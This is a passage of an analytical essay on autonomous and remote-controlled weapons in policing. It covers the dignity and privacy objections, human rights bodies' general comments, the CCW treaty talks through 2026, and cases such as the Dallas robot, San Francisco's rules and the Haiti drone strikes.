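The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticism Sharkey summarizes, objects that writers on autonomous weapons use "dignity" so broadly that it covers all of morality or merely expresses revulsion. He ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, including the rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be treated merely as a means. On this view, an attack by a machine is not in itself demeaning. Living in dread of unpredictable weapons might violate a person's dignity, but remote-controlled missiles also cause dread.

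Sharkey agrees with Heyns that autonomous weapons offend dignity. But she advises against relying on that argument alone, because other weapons also offend dignity and people disagree about what the word means.

Birnbacher's criticism is weaker for policing than for war. He thinks a soldier's dignity is hardly at issue, because soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, while civilians usually can't avoid the danger. The people police deal with are in the same position as those civilians. His account therefore gives some support to Heyns's view that autonomous weapons are worse in policing, even though he rejects Heyns's broader use of the word "dignity".

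Human Rights Watch restates the objection in a later report, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). It argues that a machine can't respect the value of a human life because it is not a living being, and that its algorithms reduce people to data points. No technical advance could answer this version of the objection, but it still doesn't explain what extra wrong the victim suffers. Brehm's duty to individuate force is a stronger basis because it comes from case law and doesn't require agreement on what dignity is.

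### Privacy and the duty to protect

Spagnolo extends the case to privacy and discrimination, which Heyns's argument does not emphasize. A robot needs a lot of information about the people in a scene to assess it well, so a state that wants its robots to avoid wrongful deaths has a reason to watch everyone. The waterworks system might need the woman's medical records to identify her as deaf. The European Court has ruled against Hungarian and Russian surveillance laws for lack of adequate safeguards, and Spagnolo expects police robots to face the same test. He also warns of discrimination, citing a ProPublica investigation that found racial bias in software used in American courts. These problems also arise with remote-controlled drones that carry the same cameras, so they aren't specific to autonomous weapons.

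States must also protect people's lives, including from private attackers. A test from the 1998 case *Osman v. United Kingdom* is whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person. Spagnolo infers that an operator who sees a robot about to harm someone must stop it, and that a state using fully autonomous machines must constantly check that they work properly. But the duty could also be a reason to use autonomous weapons. If only an autonomous weapon could have stopped a gunman in time, his victims' families might ask why the police didn't have one.

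When someone dies, the state has to investigate. Spagnolo doubts that relatives would accept an explanation made up of probabilities and algorithms, and he notes that publishing how a system works is of little use if nobody can understand it. States may not publish much. Chengeta (2016), in *Can robcop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement rules*, expected as little transparency about autonomous weapons as there had been about armed drones.

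## Have law and police practice followed Heyns?

Human rights bodies adopted much of Heyns's rule within a few years, though only in non-binding guidance for states. The treaty talks on autonomous weapons have dealt with war, not policing. Police forces have meanwhile begun to use armed robots and drones, but in the best-known cases a person still decides when to use force.

### The African Commission

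The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights oversees the African Charter, the continent's main human rights treaty. In June 2015, one of its working groups met in Kigali to develop a detailed interpretation of the Charter's right to life, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights Developing Right to Life* (2015). In November, the Commission adopted this interpretation as its *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015).

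In paragraph 35, which the legal website Just Security quotes, the Commission calls for "meaningful human control" over any machine autonomy "in the selection of human targets or the use of force". Those words would cover a robot that fires tear gas as well as one that fires bullets. But they appear among the Commission's remarks on weapons in armed conflict, so a government could argue that they don't apply to its police. Kiai and Heyns instead cited paragraph 31 to support their rule that officers must stay personally in control of force.

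The Commission classes the comment as soft law, so the comment itself does not bind states. But the Commission also says that the comment sets no new standards, and holds that the Charter, which does bind states, already requires what the comment describes.

Heyns had been urging governments since 2014 to adopt the test of meaningful human control, so the Commission's comment and the joint report probably aren't independent of each other.

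### The Human Rights Committee

Heyns was a member of the Human Rights Committee when it adopted General Comment No. 36, on the right to life, in 2018. The Committee's general comments are not binding, but they are the most authoritative readings of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined.

The Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. Human Rights Watch's April 2025 report quotes it as saying that states should not develop or deploy such weapons, in peacetime or in war, unless it is clear that their use would respect that right. Because the statement covers peacetime, it applies to policing. It is weaker than a ban because it allows an exception, but the state must show that its weapon is lawful. Heyns thought no state could show this in policing,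 because the law requires a human judgment about each person, but a government with a very accurate robot could read the Committee's statement as permission.

General Comment No. 37, on peaceful assembly, is closer to what Heyns had recommended. He led the drafting as the Committee's rapporteur, and the Committee adopted it in July 2020, a few months before his term ended. It rules out fully autonomous weapons in the policing of assemblies, even if the machines prove reliable.

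But the Committee described these weapons as able to use *lethal* force on participants without meaningful human intervention. Heyns had dropped the word "lethal" in 2014 because it left out most of what a police robot would do. Under General Comment No. 37, the outright ban arguably doesn't cover a drone that gases anyone who crosses a line outside parliament, though the drone would still have to meet the ordinary tests of necessity and proportionality. The joint report's recommendation was broader and covered any autonomous weapon without meaningful human control.

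### The guidance on less-lethal weapons

In 2020, the UN human rights office published guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement, which Heyns helped prepare with other academics and police specialists. The guidance covers testing, training and reporting. For each of the main kinds of weapon, such as batons, chemical irritants, electric-shock devices, plastic bullets and water cannon, it advises when use is lawful and when it is especially dangerous.

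The handbook met much of Heyns's request for expert work on the weapons police already carried. He had also wanted experts to settle whether unmanned weapons could be lawful in policing at all, which a handbook on the use of particular weapons does not do. Like the general comments, it has effect only if governments and courts choose to follow it.

### A treaty process about war

The main talks on a possible treaty on autonomous weapons are still those under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which Heyns had said could not produce a ban covering policing. The convention's terms support his view. When its members extended it to civil wars in 2001, they expressly left out riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict.

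From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts, known as the GGE on LAWS, drafted elements for a possible agreement. The December version of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) partly addressed Heyns's complaint about the word "lethal". It counted a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapons system even if someone used it only to injure people or damage objects. However, its rules started from the rights of "the parties to an armed conflict" and did not mention policing or human rights law.

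The draft called for human judgment and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict). This wording left a little room for human rights law, which is also part of international law. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report of September 2026 referred only to humanitarian law, after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes.

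The group's chair described the final wording a little differently, speaking of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict" in an automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That could include human rights law, which still applies during war. Neither version covers a police force in peacetime.

The UN General Assembly can address more than war, and its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. But in the same resolution, the Assembly asks the CCW's members to finish their work. It also declares that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but doesn't say the same about human rights law. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in an Assembly committee for a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163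 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such a large majority puts pressure on the states that object, but Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

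Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the account is partisan, but it gives the successive drafts in detail. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

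The members therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under humanitarian law, with a report due in 2028. They did not say whether it would be binding, but even a binding protocol would cover war, not policing. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

### The view that existing law is enough

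Russia told the preparatory meeting that September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In its view, international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and autonomous weapons could even reduce harm in war. It accepted that humans must control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that the United States also considered existing law sufficient. Turkey agreed to join the consensus on the experts' report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

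Applied to policing, this position partly resembles Heyns's. He and Kiai also believed that existing law was enough to settle one important point, that an officer must control each release of force.

But the states that call existing law sufficient mostly mean humanitarian law, so their argument offers little guidance to police. And if each state may choose its own form of control, a government that wants gas-firing drones around its parliament can decide that drawing a line on a map is enough. Explicit rules would be useful mainly to prevent such interpretations.

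### Treaties that would reach the police

Human Rights Watch's 2025 report argues for a treaty that would apply in law enforcement as well as in war. The treaty's first rule would require meaningful human control over "the use of force". Human Rights Watch chose that phrase because it describes conduct rather than a type of weapon and fits police operations as well as battles. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that by their nature lack such control, and those that target people.

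The ban on targeting people would matter most to police, because they nearly always use force against a person, whereas soldiers may use autonomous weapons against tanks and missiles. The ban would cover almost every autonomous police weapon, and no one would have to decide how much human control is "meaningful". It would probably also forbid the facial-recognition weapon that Heyns was willing to allow against a hostage-taker. Anyone who thinks that weapon is acceptable has a reason to prefer Heyns's rule, even though it is harder to apply.

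The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, proposed a similar rule, mainly for a different reason. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people, mainly because of the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that police might acquire such weapons once they were developed for war, and that police use of them would likely violate human rights law.

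A ban on development is probably the most promising way for a treaty about war to protect people from police robots. If no army could develop the weapons, police would have fewer suppliers, though a company could still design a stun drone for police alone. The experts' draft contained no ban on development when the ICRC wrote, and the final report dropped its references to design and development, as Human Rights Watch noted.

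### Facing a machine

Most of the legal objections in the 2025 report follow Heyns's arguments, but one concerns the behaviour of the person the robot is watching. Someone confronted by an armed robot may not know what they are supposed to do. They may show more fear than they would in front of an officer, and the robot may misclassify that fear, which its own presence helped cause, as a threat and fire.

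That problem might shrink as people got used to police robots, and engineers could test for it. Human Rights Watch also argued that a machine could not talk to people well enough to calm a situation down. This objection is now weak as a claim about language, because AI systems can hold a fluent spoken conversation, but it is much less certain that a frightened man would put down his gun because an armed robot asked him to.

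Another argument is that fear of autonomous weapons could keep people away from protests, especially under abusive governments. That is plausible, but it applies to remote-controlled drones too, because protesters can't tell whether a person or a computer controls an armed drone's weapons.

### The Dallas robot

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, during a protest against police killings. Officers cornered him in a college building, where he exchanged fire with them, said he wanted to kill more and claimed to have planted bombs. After negotiations failed, police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to Johnson and set off the explosive, killing him. This was apparently the first time that police in the United States had used a robot to kill someone.

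People chose Johnson as the target, decided to kill him, steered the robot and detonated the explosive. The robot was a remote-controlled weapon, so its use is not a precedent for autonomous weapons.

The case is still hard to judge under the "protect life" principle. Johnson had just killed five people and was still armed, and the police chief, David Brown, said that other options would have put officers in grave danger. A grand jury declined to charge the officers. But Johnson was cornered, the talks had gone on for a long time, and Heyns measured an immediate threat in "seconds, not hours". The robot also let officers reach him without exposing themselves, which gave them more time to consider waiting or trying something milder, whereas the explosive charge, once in place, offered no milder way to end the standoff.

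Kiai and Heyns had urged caution with remote-controlled force, but Dallas police improvised the weapon during the emergency, so nobody had worked out beforehand what caution would involve.

### Rules for armed police robots

San Francisco tried to set rules for police use of lethal robots in advance. A 2021 California law requires local elected bodies to approve how police use military-style equipment. In November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with robots in extreme cases if a senior officer authorized it. After a public outcry, the board reversed itself the following week. The robots were remote-controlled, so a human would have made the decision to kill. The dispute still supports one of Heyns's points about legality, that rules on force should be public before police act on them.

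North Dakota had passed a law earlier, in 2015. The original bill would have barred police from putting any weapon on a drone, but legislators narrowed the ban to lethal weapons. The ban does not cover drones that fire tear gas or electric-shock darts, whether a person or a machine decides to fire. These are the devices that companies had been most eager to offer police, and Heyns feared that rules limited to lethal weapons would leave them out.

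### Who decides to fire now?

In 2022, Axon, the company that makes the Taser, announced plans for a drone that could stun a gunman in a school. A human operator would have decided when to fire. Even so, nine of the twelve members of the company's ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, now offers schools drones that human pilots fly remotely and that can spray an attacker with pepper gel or fly into him.

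In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana actually used remote-controlled drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi. The danger in such a case comes less from decisions made by a machine than from the difficulty of aiming gas at one person in a packed crowd and how easily a distant operator can release more.

Israel's remote-controlled gun turrets in the occupied West Bank are closer to the line between remote control and autonomy. The Israeli army installed them in 2022 at places including Hebron. They can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software tracks the target, and a soldier decides whether to shoot. If the soldier has picked out a person and judged that force is needed, the software does much the same job as the computer that links Heyns's police snipers. If the software also suggests whom to shoot, and the soldier has a second or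 two to agree, the human decision may be little more than a formality. Outsiders can rarely check which happens, because the army and the manufacturer usually hold the evidence.

The deadliest recent example is in Haiti, where a government task force began attacking armed gangs with explosive drones in March 2025. That September, a strike in Cité Soleil, a poor district of the capital, killed at least eight children, according to residents and activists. In October, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said most of the strikes were probably unlawful under human rights law. Because people pilot the drones and choose the targets, Heyns's proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented any of the strikes, but the older rules on intentional killing and precaution might have if the task force had followed them.
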